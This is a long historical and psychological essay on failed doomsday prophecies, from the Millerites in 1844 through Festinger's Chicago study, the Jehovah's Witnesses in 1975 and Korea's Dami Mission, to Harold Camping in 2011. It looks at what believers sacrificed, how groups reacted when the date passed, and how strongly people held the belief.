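Nobody counted how many people took any of these steps. The usual figure for the movement's size comes from Miller, who estimated about 50,000 believers in nearly a thousand congregations, with about 200 ministers and 500 public lecturers. He was estimating the results of his own work and had no register. The crop losses are also hard to measure. The Herald says the practice spread widely through northern New England but gives no number of farms.

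### Ascension robes and asylums

Francis Nichol examined the charges against the Millerites in his book *The Midnight Cry* (1944) and rejected as legend the popular story that they put on white "ascension robes" to be ready to rise into the sky. In *The Growth of the Millerite Legend* (1952), he complained that histories, newspapers and encyclopedias had been passing down a "strange and wondrous story" about the group for a hundred years.

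Nichol edited the main Seventh-day Adventist church paper, and McKinnie (2007), in *Register of the F. D. Nichol Collection*, calls him an "unapologetic defender" of the faith. He admits in his preface, *From the Author to the Reader of This Book*, that he gave up the idea of writing a detached history, partly because he felt a spiritual kinship with the Millerites. But he had read more than 800 letters to and from Miller. Himes said that he had denied the story in print hundreds of times and offered his accusers space to prove it, and that none of them tried. Both men were defending the Millerites, but nobody seems to have produced a good witness who supports the story. There is much better evidence for the abandoned crops, which the Millerites' own newspaper reported.

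One of the stories about strange gatherings was true. On 21 October a man who claimed to have had a vision led about 150 people out of Philadelphia, and they camped in a field under two large tents. All but about a dozen went home the next morning. Miller and most other leaders disapproved of the gathering.

The insanity charge is better supported, since it came from the doctors who ran the asylums. In his report for 1843, Samuel Woodward, superintendent of the state asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, blamed Millerism for 15 admissions, nearly 7 percent of the year's total. Some of these patients were believers too ecstatic to eat or drink. Others had never converted but were terrified that Miller might be right. Woodward thought it understandable that the doctrine unsettled people, because the predicted time was so near and the argument for it seemed so mathematical. Amariah Brigham, who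 ran the asylum at Utica, New York, put more weight on lost sleep. One of his patients had gone to a meeting out of curiosity, sat up for several nights studying the Bible, and resolved not to eat until the world ended.

Numbers and Numbers (1993), in *Millerism and Madness*, collected such cases from the reports of some two dozen asylums and the clinical records of three. They found at least 170 patients in the middle third of the nineteenth century whose doctors gave Millerism as a cause. If all 170 were believers, that would be about one in 300 of Miller's 50,000. The true number of breakdowns could be much higher, because many families cared for the sick at home and some asylums recorded no causes. It could also be lower, because some patients whose doctors blamed Millerism might have fallen ill without it. *Religion and insanity in America from colonial times to 1900*, a thesis based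 on asylum records, adds that opponents used the idea of "religious insanity" to discredit movements such as Miller's.

The dates of admission are more informative than the total, because admissions should have jumped after October 1844 if the failed prophecy had driven large numbers of people mad. Numbers and Numbers checked two asylums, New Hampshire and Utica, for such a jump and found none. Patients whom doctors classed as Millerites kept arriving in small numbers into the 1850s, and one entered the New Hampshire asylum as late as 1862.

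### After the day passed

The violence began before the date. On Saturday 12 October a mob broke into the Millerites' Tabernacle in Boston while it was closed for cleaning, and the mayor had to drive the mob out. The next day crowds broke up meetings in several other cities. In Baltimore one preacher was arrested for teaching the doctrine, and a court released him until after the 22nd. After the day had passed, believers who went out had to endure neighbours asking why they had not gone up yet.

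The Herald's next issue told believers to look after anyone destitute without asking outsiders for help. It recommended a committee and a single treasury in each town, because people had been claiming aid from several donors at once. No total survives for the losses or the relief. Most of the country had farmed and traded as usual, so a family with an empty barn could still buy or beg food. In Millerite belief, Christ's return did not depend on what believers did with their property, so they had no reason to destroy more of it when he did not come, unlike Nongqawuse's followers when her prophecies failed.

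Many congregations kept meeting. On 13 November, *The Advent Herald* reported the usual attendance at meetings in New York, and new converts. Miller at first expected Christ within the same Jewish year, which ended in the spring of 1845. In his *Apology*, published that August, he admitted he had been wrong about the time. He still thought his calculation was off by only a few years, because the chronology he had used might be off by that much.

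Miller did not regret preaching a date. He wrote that he would have felt far more remorse if he had believed people were in danger, kept silent, and been right about the danger. In a letter of November 1844 he had argued that the warning could do no harm even if the day passed. He was considering only the effect on people's souls. Miller had never taught anyone to neglect ordinary duties, but by the time he endorsed the date in October, farmers had already left their crops to rot because of it.

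Other Adventists set new dates, and those passed too. One group kept the old date and changed the event. James White, a founder of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, defended this view in *Sketches of the Christian Life and Public Labors of William Miller* (1875). He argued that Miller's dates had withstood every test, that people had moved to later ones only because the first had passed, and that Miller's mistake was about what would happen. White's side of the movement taught that the sanctuary of Daniel 8:14 was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its innermost room on 22 October 1844 to begin a last work of judgement. They kept most of Snow's comparison with the high priest, but the day now marked the priest's going in, whereas Snow had expected him to come out. Nobody could check whether this had happened. The church that grew from this teaching organised formally in 1863 and now has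 millions of members. Miller had died in 1849. In his *Apology* he had rejected every theory that made the October movement a fulfilment of prophecy, and had called it "dishonest" to claim that the Millerites had not been mistaken.

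## Belief after the date has passed: Chicago in 1954 and Jehovah's Witnesses in 1975

Many Millerites still expected Christ after he failed to appear on 22 October 1844. In 1954 the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter observed how people react to such a failure by posing as believers and joining a small group near Chicago that expected a flood on 21 December. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when no flood came, the members kept their beliefs and began recruiting. They thought the members' sacrifices helped to explain this. If they were right, an irreversible act does harm both through the loss it causes and by making the mistake harder to admit. But archival research has badly undermined the Chicago study. Its finding about recruiting also did not hold for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose leaders encouraged them to expect the end in 1975 and whose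 records show recruiting falling after the failure.

### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote. She believed they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would pick up her and her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Both had been Christian missionaries and had taken up the occult before they met her.

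*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) reconstructs what happened from Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time. The Laugheads gave up the most. Shortly before the date, Charles's university forced him out for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. By early January the couple had reportedly sold their house in Michigan. A probate court took custody of their youngest daughter because of accusations that Charles was insane.

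Most of the others risked much less. Of the 33 people who attended meetings at the Laugheads' home, the psychologists judged only eight to be heavily committed, and thought that 18 could hardly be called members. Preparing for the journey required almost nothing of members, who learned a password, carried a stamped envelope as a passport and took all the metal off their clothes.

On 20 December the group gathered at Martin's house. Several times before morning she sent everyone into the back yard to meet a saucer. Early on the 21st she received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Until then she had predicted that the flood would come whatever anyone did. The idea that the group could prevent it appeared only after the prediction had failed. The members had previously turned away most reporters, but now they offered them the news. They also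 announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, in case the saucers still came.

### The theory of cognitive dissonance

Festinger and his colleagues had predicted that people who believe something wholeheartedly and have taken "irrevocable actions" because of it will often become more convinced, and newly eager to convert others, when they meet undeniable evidence that they are wrong. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Why People Won’t Change Their Mind* (2021) quotes the passage describing this, which is the best known in their book.

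They set five conditions for this. The person must be deeply convinced and must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and the person must recognise that this has happened. The person must also have the support of other believers, since someone who faces the failure alone will usually give up the belief.

Festinger called the mechanism cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. They reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Laughead could not get his job back by changing his mind, and he could see that Illinois had not flooded. But he could still reinterpret the failed prediction and look for converts, whose agreement would make the belief seem more likely.

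To confirm the theory, the psychologists had to show that the group recruited little before the failure and much more afterwards.

### What the archive shows

The psychologists reported a brief burst of publicity in August and September 1954, then secrecy, and then the eager calls to the press. Kelly found much more recruiting before the date. From April, Martin received messages telling her to spread the news. She tried to convert local high-school students, which annoyed the police and parents' groups. Laughead sent his first letter to more than fifty recipients. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them had published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it that September. In the letter, Laughead announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings.

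The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December a man selling cemetery plots came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The psychologists treated the first conversation as part of a quiet period and the second as an example of energetic recruiting, because by then a saucer had already failed to arrive when first expected.

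That missed appointment weakens some of Kelly's evidence too. He cites notes from 18 and 19 December as proof that the group was recruiting before the prophecy failed. One of them describes Martin handing visitors over to "lieutenants". But by then the group had already been disappointed once, so the notes fit either account. The letters and the planned book are better evidence because they go back to the summer.

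The observers' influence is a more serious problem. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts the authors and their paid observers at a third of the group's membership. Martin greeted Riecken as "Brother Henry" and told him he was a favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of people like Williams as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When a psychologist from the university came to check on the Laughead children before the predicted date, Williams told her to stop investigating, and the psychologist's boss then had her drop it.

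Riecken also set off the events that led to the new message. After the saucers failed to come, Martin offered a first explanation, and Riecken mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered with a long speech about holding on. Riecken then went back inside and announced that all his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message about the light. She had tried to explain the failure before Riecken intervened, so she might have settled on something similar without him. But because he did intervene, that night can't be used as evidence of what believers do when left to themselves.

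### Did Martin stop believing?

The group broke up within weeks. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin later moved to the American Southwest and then to Mount Shasta in California, where she taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly reports that none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings mentions the 1954 prophecy or the message that replaced it. He concludes that she recanted, and that the psychologists knew their account was false.

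"Recanted" may be too strong. In his remark about spirits, Laughead still claimed that the event had happened, but invisibly, as the Adventists did about 22 October 1844. Kelly notes that Martin told an Arizona newspaper within two years that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm, but she doesn't seem to have stopped expecting one. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) opens with a message dated 1985 and attributed to "Mrs. Keech", the psychologists' name for Martin in their book. It warns of coming winds, fires and floods, and says that those who obey will not be harmed.

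Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, raised a related objection, telling The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly replies in his paper that a wider belief in aliens doesn't count. Festinger and his colleagues never expected the Millerites to give up Christianity, only Miller's prediction, so by the same standard the book's claim requires Martin's followers to have kept believing in her particular prophecy. That seems right as a test of the book. But the wider belief matters for judging whether these people would trust another psychic, and the psychologists reported that the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 on a different medium's word.

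Psychologists have defended the theory of cognitive dissonance more than the 1956 study. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a repost of an article by Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that Festinger never claimed that belief always hardens after a failure or that the effect lasts. The Harmon-Joneses call the study's methods highly subjective and rely instead on the thousands of experiments since. In one from 1975, Christians who accepted an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God became more convinced of his divinity. Laboratories that jointly repeated a different kind of dissonance experiment in 2024 had mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, but those with more choice about writing it did not shift further, although the theory predicts that they should. The Harmon-Joneses argue that the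 comparison was poor because even the low-choice group felt fairly free.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that people adjust their beliefs to ease discomfort, but they provide little evidence about whether a group recruits after a failed date. The field studies mostly found that groups do not. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study, subtitled *A Report of a Failure to Replicate*, of a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its prophecy failed.

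### How the Watch Tower Society raised hopes for 1975

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God will soon destroy the wicked at Armageddon and restore the earth for the faithful. The Watch Tower Society, which publishes their literature, had been setting dates long before 1975. Its founder, Charles Taze Russell, expected human governments to fall by the end of 1914, and early that year some of his followers gave away belongings and left their jobs. The Society later taught that God's kingdom had begun in heaven in 1914, a claim nobody could check.

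The next president, Joseph Rutherford, made that kind of rescue harder by predicting that the biblical patriarchs would return to life on earth in 1925. When they didn't, he admitted his mistake and described the date as an opinion. The Society stopped naming years. In 1929, however, it bought land in San Diego and built a mansion there, which Rutherford later said was for the returning patriarchs. It sold the house in 1948.

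In 1966 the Society began to write about 1975. Its chronology put the creation of Adam in the autumn of 4026 BC. There is no year 0, so 6,000 years from then ended in the autumn of 1975. Like medieval chroniclers, the Society relied on the idea of a sabbatical millennium, and wrote that it would be appropriate for Christ's thousand-year reign to begin at the same time as the seventh millennium of human history.

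The Society did not say that this would happen. In 1966 Frederick Franz, then its vice-president, asked an audience whether Armageddon would be over by 1975. He answered "It could!" and added, "But we are not saying." The Society called its chronology "trustworthy" that year, but by 1968 called it only "reasonably accurate (but admittedly not infallible)". Yet an article that same year in *The Watchtower*, its main public magazine, warned readers against "toying with" Jesus's words that nobody knows the day or the hour.

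The Society made bolder statements when it addressed only members. In 1968 it told Witnesses in its monthly bulletin that less than a hundred months remained of the 6,000 years, and asked what they could do in that time. Speakers at conventions used the slogan "Stay alive till '75". In May 1974 the Society told members it had heard of Witnesses selling their homes and property to spend the rest of their days in "pioneer" service, which meant preaching for at least 60 hours a month. It called this "a fine way to spend the short time remaining". The same year, the head of the Dutch branch told Witnesses at a convention to sell their houses and everything else they owned, and work out how long they could live on the money. When the Society reported on that series of conventions to the public in *The Watchtower*, it said that its publications "have never said that the world's end would come then".

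Witnesses sold possessions, cashed in insurance policies and put off operations. One former member told the sociologist Andrew Holden that he had cancelled his insurance and endowments and never bought a house, because he was sure he wouldn't need one. He and his wife had not wanted to put their children's names down for school. Nobody seems to have counted how many Witnesses did this kind of thing.

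The Society hinted that the end might come in 1975 but gave no probability, so each Witness had to estimate one. A Witness who thought the chance was even also had to accept an even chance of needing somewhere to live for decades afterwards. Financially, that was a poor reason to sell a house. But selling also paid for months of preaching, and Witnesses believed that people who failed to listen would die at Armageddon. With lives apparently at stake, a much lower probability could seem high enough to justify selling. The Society praised those who sold, which encouraged others to sell without vouching for the prediction that justified it.

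### Growth before the date, losses after it

In a 1989 study, the Dutch researcher Richard Singelenberg tracked the effect in the Netherlands using the Society's own statistics. The table shows his growth rates alongside figures for other places. A Witness counts as active here if they report time spent preaching.

| Measure | Before the 1975 campaign | During it | After 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in active Witnesses, Netherlands | 2.8% (1961–66) | 10.4–12.4% (1967–75) | Decline from mid-1976, not reversed until 1980 |
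| Yearly growth, United States | – | 6% | 2% |
| Yearly growth, South Korea | – | 28% | 7% |
| Average hours of preaching per Witness per year | – | 196.8 (1974) | 140 (1977 and 1978) |

Average yearly baptisms in the Netherlands rose from 750 to 1,851 during the campaign, and the share of Dutch Witnesses who were pioneers rose from 2.3 percent to almost 8 percent. Recruiting therefore surged before the date. Afterwards the average Witness preached about 29 percent less, whereas Festinger's theory predicts an increase. Low morale is the obvious explanation, but money may also have played a part, since a pioneer who had been living on the proceeds from selling a house would have had to look for paid work once they ran out.

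Joseph Zygmunt reviewed the Witnesses' earlier failures in 1970 and found that they too led to less preaching. Those failures matter because 1975 may not have been a fair test of the theory, which requires a prediction that events could plainly refute. Saying that "it could" happen is not such a prediction. That objection is hard to make about 1914 or 1925.

Singelenberg estimated that about 5,000 Dutch Witnesses left, faced expulsion or became inactive after 1975, out of a peak of almost 28,000. Some of those who remained described the leavers to him as opportunists who had joined out of fear. One elder thought it was good that Armageddon had not come, because the failure had "separated the wheat from the chaff". People who stayed have an obvious reason to say this. The man Holden interviewed doesn't fit their description. He had joined in the early 1970s, taught the date from the platform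 and arranged his life around it, and found he could not continue.

The Society may still have gained members overall. If Dutch membership grew by at least 10.4 percent a year for nine years, it more than doubled, from about 11,000 to 28,000. Subtracting the loss of 5,000 from that peak leaves 23,000. At the earlier growth rate of 2.8 percent, membership would have reached about 17,000 at most by 1980. The comparison is rough, and other things may have drawn people in during those years, but it suggests that an organisation can hint at a date, lose many of the people it attracted and still end up larger than if it had kept quiet.

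### Who took the blame

The Society prepared an explanation a few months in advance. In May 1975 *The Watchtower* told readers that God's day of rest had begun only after the creation of Eve, and that nobody knew how long after Adam that was. The Society had previously said the gap was weeks or months, not years, but after 1975 it said the gap could be years.

In 1976 *The Watchtower* told Witnesses that they were responsible for their own disappointment. It said that God's word had not failed a disappointed believer, because "his own understanding was based on wrong premises". The Society did not say in print until March 1980 that its claims about 1975 were "to be regretted", and it still maintained that it had never made an explicit prophecy. It also continued to hint at dates. In January 1989 a *Watchtower* article said the preaching work would be finished "in our 20th century". The editors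 changed the phrase to "in our day" in that year's bound volume.

The Society was strictly right that it had made no flat prediction. But it had chosen the chronology, told members how many months were left and approved of people who sold their homes. Raymond Franz, who sat on the Witnesses' Governing Body until 1980, wrote that there had been nothing indefinite about the presentation. He was by then a critic of the organisation, and its public articles were more careful than he acknowledged, but the bulletins and convention talks support him. The careful wording protected the Society's record for accuracy, but it did not help members who had sold their houses and needed somewhere to live.

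In 1970 Zygmunt noted that the Society was phrasing the new prophecy so that it could later claim a partial, supernatural fulfilment, and he judged that another failure carried little risk. In 1975 the sociologist James Beckford likewise expected no serious disturbance. The organisation survived, as both men had expected, but growth dropped in almost every country, and in 1978 alone the Witnesses expelled almost 30,000 people. The historian of religion Mathew Schmalz thinks the leaders demanded more loyalty to draw attention away from the failed date.

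### When groups survive a failed date

Zygmunt described three ways groups adapt. They can admit they got the date wrong and either set a new one or go back to expecting the end at no particular time. They can blame someone, inside or outside the group, for delaying the event, as Sarhili did when he said the Xhosa had sold cattle they should have sacrificed. Or they can claim that the prophecy came true at least in part.

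Melton argues that the last of these is the usual outcome. He calls it spiritualization because a visible event becomes an invisible one. One of his examples is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups that expected a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing happened, a member in Michigan wrote that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy. Melton found no noticeable increase in recruiting.

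His account of Joanna Southcott shows why it is safer for a prophet to claim an invisible event than to set a new date. In 1814 Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would bear a divine child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, which faded after some months, and she died a few weeks later. George Turner saved the prophecy by saying that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When that failed, he lost his standing, and the group turned to John Wroe, who said that Shiloh would return after a period of testing whose length nobody knew.

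Melton thinks the 1956 study was wrong about what holds such groups together. A prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs, rituals and friendships, and losing it leaves the rest in place. He also caught a historical error in the study, the claim that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. But he also says that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups, and the Witnesses' figures are a clear counterexample, at least for the first few years after 1975.

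Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, tabulated the published cases and found that many groups had survived. He listed the Lubavitch Hasidim, a Jewish movement, as surviving quite well, and Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group, as weakened but alive. Chen Tao's date had failed only the year before he published, too recently for him to know whether the group would last. Dawson was also wary of relying on Martin's group because it included so many researchers, and he thought Festinger had overemphasised recruiting. Other scholars of new religions, including Jon Stone, editor of *Expecting Armageddon*, have shared his doubt about recruiting but accepted that groups usually survive.

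Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes even this. He argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because sociologists can't visit a group that broke up the week after its date, so the published cases overrepresent groups that lasted. In his reading, even in those cases the most common outcome was that the group ended. In a later paper, Kelly says that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost a large part of its membership and one is impossible to trace. Both Melton and Dawson counted Martin's group as a survivor.

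The bias makes any overall survival rate unreliable, including Kelly's. "Survival" also covers very different outcomes. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, by Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to wait for a nuclear war. An earlier study by Balch and others had found that this failure made the group lose members, conviction and enthusiasm. The group still survived, and by 1995 it had gone through a long series of further failed prophecies, so its case could be cited for either side.

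More usefully, Kelly argues that groups last longer if they take their prophecies from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they depend on a leader's own revelations. The Adventists and the Witnesses could tell members that the Bible was still true and somebody had miscalculated. When Martin's prophecy failed, her followers had less to fall back on, because her messages were its only source. Southcott's followers are an exception, though Turner found his explanation in the Book of Revelation. Size may matter as much as scripture, since the Witnesses had congregations, property and a publishing house, while Martin had a few committed followers.

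### Does sacrifice make people believe more?

The best evidence that demanding commitments change what people think comes from experiments on joining groups. Elliot Aronson and Carol Tavris explain in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* that people who went through an unpleasant initiation to join a group that turned out to be boring looked for its good points and overlooked its faults. People who got in easily could see that it was dull. But an awkward hour in a laboratory is a much smaller sacrifice than selling a house, which no experimenter could ask people to do.

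Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether making sacrifices for a date strengthens people's belief. Those who give up the most are usually those who already believed the most, so they might hold on longest even if the sacrifice changed nothing. They may also stay because they have nowhere else to go. A Witness who left could lose family and friends, and someone who had sold a home and spent the money needed their help more than ever. Membership figures would not distinguish people who stayed for these reasons from people whose belief had grown stronger.

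Outside Martin's house, Laughead told Riecken that he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. "I have to believe." This is almost exactly what Festinger's theory predicts, and it is probably the most persuasive evidence in the record of the case. But Laughead was trying to comfort a man who claimed to be losing his faith, and he was speaking within hours of the failure. By the following year he was suggesting that only their spirits had been lifted. The man who told Holden about his cancelled insurance had also arranged his life around a date, and he left. Sacrifice may delay people in giving up a date, but it didn't make either man hold on to his for good.

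## Savings spent before the Rapture: South Korea in 1992 and Harold Camping in 2011

Laughead's sacrifices may have made it harder for him to stop believing. Sacrifices are also evidence of how firmly people believed in the first place. What people do with their money is especially useful evidence, because someone who is sure of leaving the earth on a known day has no use for money afterwards. The Dami Mission, a South Korean church, expected the Rapture on 28 October 1992, and police examined its founder's finances a month before. Listeners to the American broadcaster Harold Camping expected it on 21 May 2011, and economists offered some of them money that they could collect only after that date.

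### The Dami Mission

Lee Jang Rim, the pastor who founded the Dami Mission, taught that 144,000 believers would rise to heaven at midnight on 28 October 1992 and that everyone left behind would face seven years of war and famine. The date reportedly came from a sixteen-year-old boy's vision, so followers had no calculation to check. Choi (1998), in *An Interpretation of the “Awakening Period” in New Religious Movements of Korea*, notes that Lee never specified which time zone he meant by midnight.

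The prediction spread well beyond Korea. A full-page advertisement for the date ran in USA Today a year in advance, according to Christian Research Institute Journal's *One More End-Time Scare Ends with a Whimper*. The Moscow Times' *Flash! World Didn't End Wednesday* (1992) described leaflets in Moscow and relayed a report of panic in New Guinea.

Estimates of the movement's size differ by a factor of ten, partly because they count different people. The Mission claimed 10,000 followers, according to Deseret News' *S. Korea arrests preacher, says he bilked followers*. Other sects copied the date, and The Independent put their believers at between 20,000 and 100,000. Stars and Stripes' *Koreans flock to churches for beginning of the end* (1992) reported some 10,000 people at about 200 churches on the predicted night. Some believers may have waited at home, but the highest estimates probably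 include many people who were curious or worried but did not act on the prediction.

Those who did act often quit their jobs or schools, sold their homes, gave the money to the church and left their families. Some slept and prayed together in buildings they had rented only until October. The army reported more desertions and more requests for early discharge. In Busan, twenty believers left $22,000 for the people they expected to remain on earth. Nobody seems to have counted the homes sold or jobs quit, and the Los Angeles Times' *Leading ‘Rapture’ Church Disbands* (1992) gives only a rough figure of "possibly thousands" of people who made such sacrifices.

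Some of the harm came before the predicted date. At least four followers reportedly killed themselves. Chang-Young Mun, 36, died of malnutrition in September after fasting for more than forty days at the Mission's church in Los Angeles. One woman, who had tried for three years to conceive, reportedly ended a pregnancy at seven months because she thought she should not be pregnant when the end came.

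### Bonds that matured after the end of the world

Families begged the police to step in because they feared mass suicides. But the law protected Lee's preaching, and the police needed evidence of a crime. McCarthy (1992) reports in *End is nigh for Korean preacher* that the police became suspicious when they learned that Lee had received about 3 billion won in donations and was illegally changing some of it into dollars. They raided his house and arrested him in late September.

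The best-known detail of the case is that Lee held bonds that would mature after the date he predicted for the Rapture. Two newspapers reported this at the time of his arrest, but they gave different maturity years. Deseret News, citing prosecutors, described $380,000 worth of bonds, some maturing the following May. McCarthy described 300 million won in bonds maturing in 1995. These were almost certainly the same bonds, because both reports put them at about a tenth of the money Lee had taken. He may have held some of each maturity. A later version, in which he collected $4.4 million to buy bonds, doesn't fit the arrest reports. The basic claim holds up, although it comes entirely from the police and prosecutors.

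The bonds are weaker evidence of insincerity than they seem. An owner can usually sell a bond before it matures, so buying one due in 1995 doesn't prove that Lee expected to be on earth then. He could have been storing money to spend by October. But the police found the bonds, along with large amounts of cash, only a month before the predicted date. If Lee was certain of the date and thought that people would suffer terribly unless he warned them, he had a strong reason to spend the money on warnings while he could.

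Someone who thought the prophecy likely but not certain might have done roughly what Lee did and kept a tenth in reserve. The bonds are therefore stronger evidence that he had doubts than that he didn't believe the prophecy. The police, however, suspected that he was planning to flee the country. Even if he did believe it, he had told his followers that the date was definite and accepted their homes and savings, while keeping a reserve that many of them no longer had.

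In December a court sentenced Lee to two years in prison for fraud. According to The Independent's *Doomsday preacher jailed*, the judge said Lee had apologised but deserved punishment for the harm he had done to his followers. The following May a court reduced the sentence, probably on appeal, to one year and a $26,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for seven years. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Jails, Fines Doomsday Preacher* put the sum then in dispute at $1.3 million, about a third of the $4 million alleged at his arrest. Lee denied spending any of it on himself, according to Christianity Today's *World Scene* (1993). The conviction doesn't show whether Lee believed his prediction, because he could have expected the world to end and still taken money dishonestly.

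Lee's followers could have read about the bonds a month before the date, but many carried on. Huang Kyung-sun, a Dami evangelist, told reporters that the charge was false and that everyone had donated freely. On 28 October, while Lee was in jail, about a thousand people came to the Mission's church in Seoul. His arrest had not refuted the prophecy, because the vision behind it was reportedly someone else's and other churches were preaching the same date.

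Police barricaded the church's windows and the stairs to the roof to prevent suicides, and 1,500 riot officers waited outside. Ten minutes after midnight a boy shouted from a window, "Nothing's happening!" Stars and Stripes' *Korean doomsday leaders could face fraud charges* (1992) reported that disillusioned worshippers attacked their preachers the next day. Within a week the Mission had disbanded and apologised to the nation. This fits poorly with Festinger's theory, because the Mission's members had given up far more than most of Dorothy Martin's followers and had thousands of fellow believers to support them. However, a jailed leader and a hostile public would have made it hard to continue in any case.

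### Harold Camping's arithmetic

Camping, a civil engineer by training, was president of Family Radio, a Christian network based in Oakland, California. In *1994?*, a book he published himself in 1992, he predicted that the world would end in September 1994. When it did not, he said he had made a mathematical error.

Camping's main argument for 2011 began with Noah's flood, which he dated to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God gives Noah seven days' warning. Camping believed this warning also predicted the end of the world, with each day standing for a thousand years. He based that reading on the same biblical verse as the chroniclers who had calculated the year 6000. Because there is no year 0, 7,000 years after 4990 BC is AD 2011. Genesis says the flood began on the seventeenth day of the second month, which Camping matched to 21 May.

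He also counted the days from the crucifixion, which he put on 1 April AD 33. From then to 1 April 2011 is 1,978 years, or 722,449 days. Camping added 51 days to get to 21 May, which made 722,500. In his system the number 5 stood for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven, and

(5 × 10 × 17)² = 722,500.

The match is exact only if both 1 April and 21 May count as full days. Ordinary subtraction gives 50 days between them, which leaves the total one short. Camping also chose which numbers were meaningful and decided to square their product, which gave him many chances to find a match. The date of the flood did not lead him straight to 2011 either. He had published that date in 1970, more than twenty years before he settled on 1994.

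Camping was more confident in his second prediction, even though his first had failed in 1994. The title of his book about the first date had a question mark, but he said that 21 May 2011 would be the day of judgement "beyond the shadow of a doubt". He expected a great earthquake to move around the world that day, striking each time zone at about six in the evening, and the universe to be destroyed on 21 October.

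### What Camping and his followers spent

Family Radio's campaign included more than 5,000 billboards in countries including the Dominican Republic and Ethiopia, and a convoy of motor homes that toured North America. It reportedly cost over $100 million, which the network raised by selling and swapping broadcasting stations. Matt Tuter, a former employee, said Camping had spent the money "like no tomorrow". The network gave up stations that would have kept their value if the world did not end, whereas Lee held on to assets that would pay out after the date he had predicted. This is fairly good evidence that Camping believed what he said, although the money was not his own.

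Followers also bought advertising with their own money. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, spent $140,000 of his savings on it. Marie Exley of Colorado Springs bought space on park benches. Others stopped paying into their children's college funds or sold their homes. Adrienne and Joel Martinez, who had a two-year-old daughter and were expecting another child that June, left their jobs in New York. They told National Public Radio that they had budgeted so that they would have no money left on 21 May.

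Some of the people harmed most lived far from Camping's base in Oakland. In early May about 5,000 Hmong, members of an ethnic minority, gathered in a remote district of Vietnam to wait for Christ. One pastor said that a translation of Camping's prediction had influenced about 300 of his parishioners to go, and that they had sold their belongings to pay for the bus. It isn't clear how many of the others had heard of Camping. The government broke up the gathering and arrested some people, and many others reportedly went into hiding. In Russia, a fourteen-year-old girl killed herself on 21 May. Her family told a tabloid that she had been afraid of the sufferings Camping predicted.

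### Five dollars now or five hundred afterwards

The $140,000 Fitzpatrick spent does not show how sure he was. Like the Jehovah's Witnesses who sold their houses to preach, he may have thought a modest probability was reason enough to warn people.

In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) measured belief without this complication. Before 21 May they offered Family Radio followers a choice between a small payment immediately and a larger one, of up to $500, after that date. Taking the small payment did nothing to warn or save anyone, so the main reason to prefer it was an expectation that money would be useless by the time the larger one arrived.

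People might also refuse to wait because they are impatient, or because they doubt that the researchers will pay. The economists therefore made the same offer to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists. Adventists still believe that Christ will return soon, but their church no longer names a day. If impatience or distrust explained the choices, the Adventists should have turned down the later money too.

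The Adventists, who believed in a coming end but had no date for it, were willing to wait for fairly small increases in payment, as people usually are in experiments of this kind. Nearly all the Family Radio followers, who had a date, chose $5 at once over any later amount, including $500. The samples totaled only a few dozen people, but the difference was very large.

The choice implies a remarkably high credence. Suppose a follower gives probability *q* to still being on earth and able to spend the later payment. Leaving impatience aside, $5 now is worth more than $500 later only if

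500*q* < 5, so *q* < 0.01.

She would have to be more than 99 percent sure of the date to prefer $5 today to $500 in a few weeks. Impatience changes this only slightly. If she normally valued $10 in a few weeks the same as $5 today, the $500 would be worth $250 to her now, and the threshold would fall to 98 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Camping was right should still have waited for the $500.

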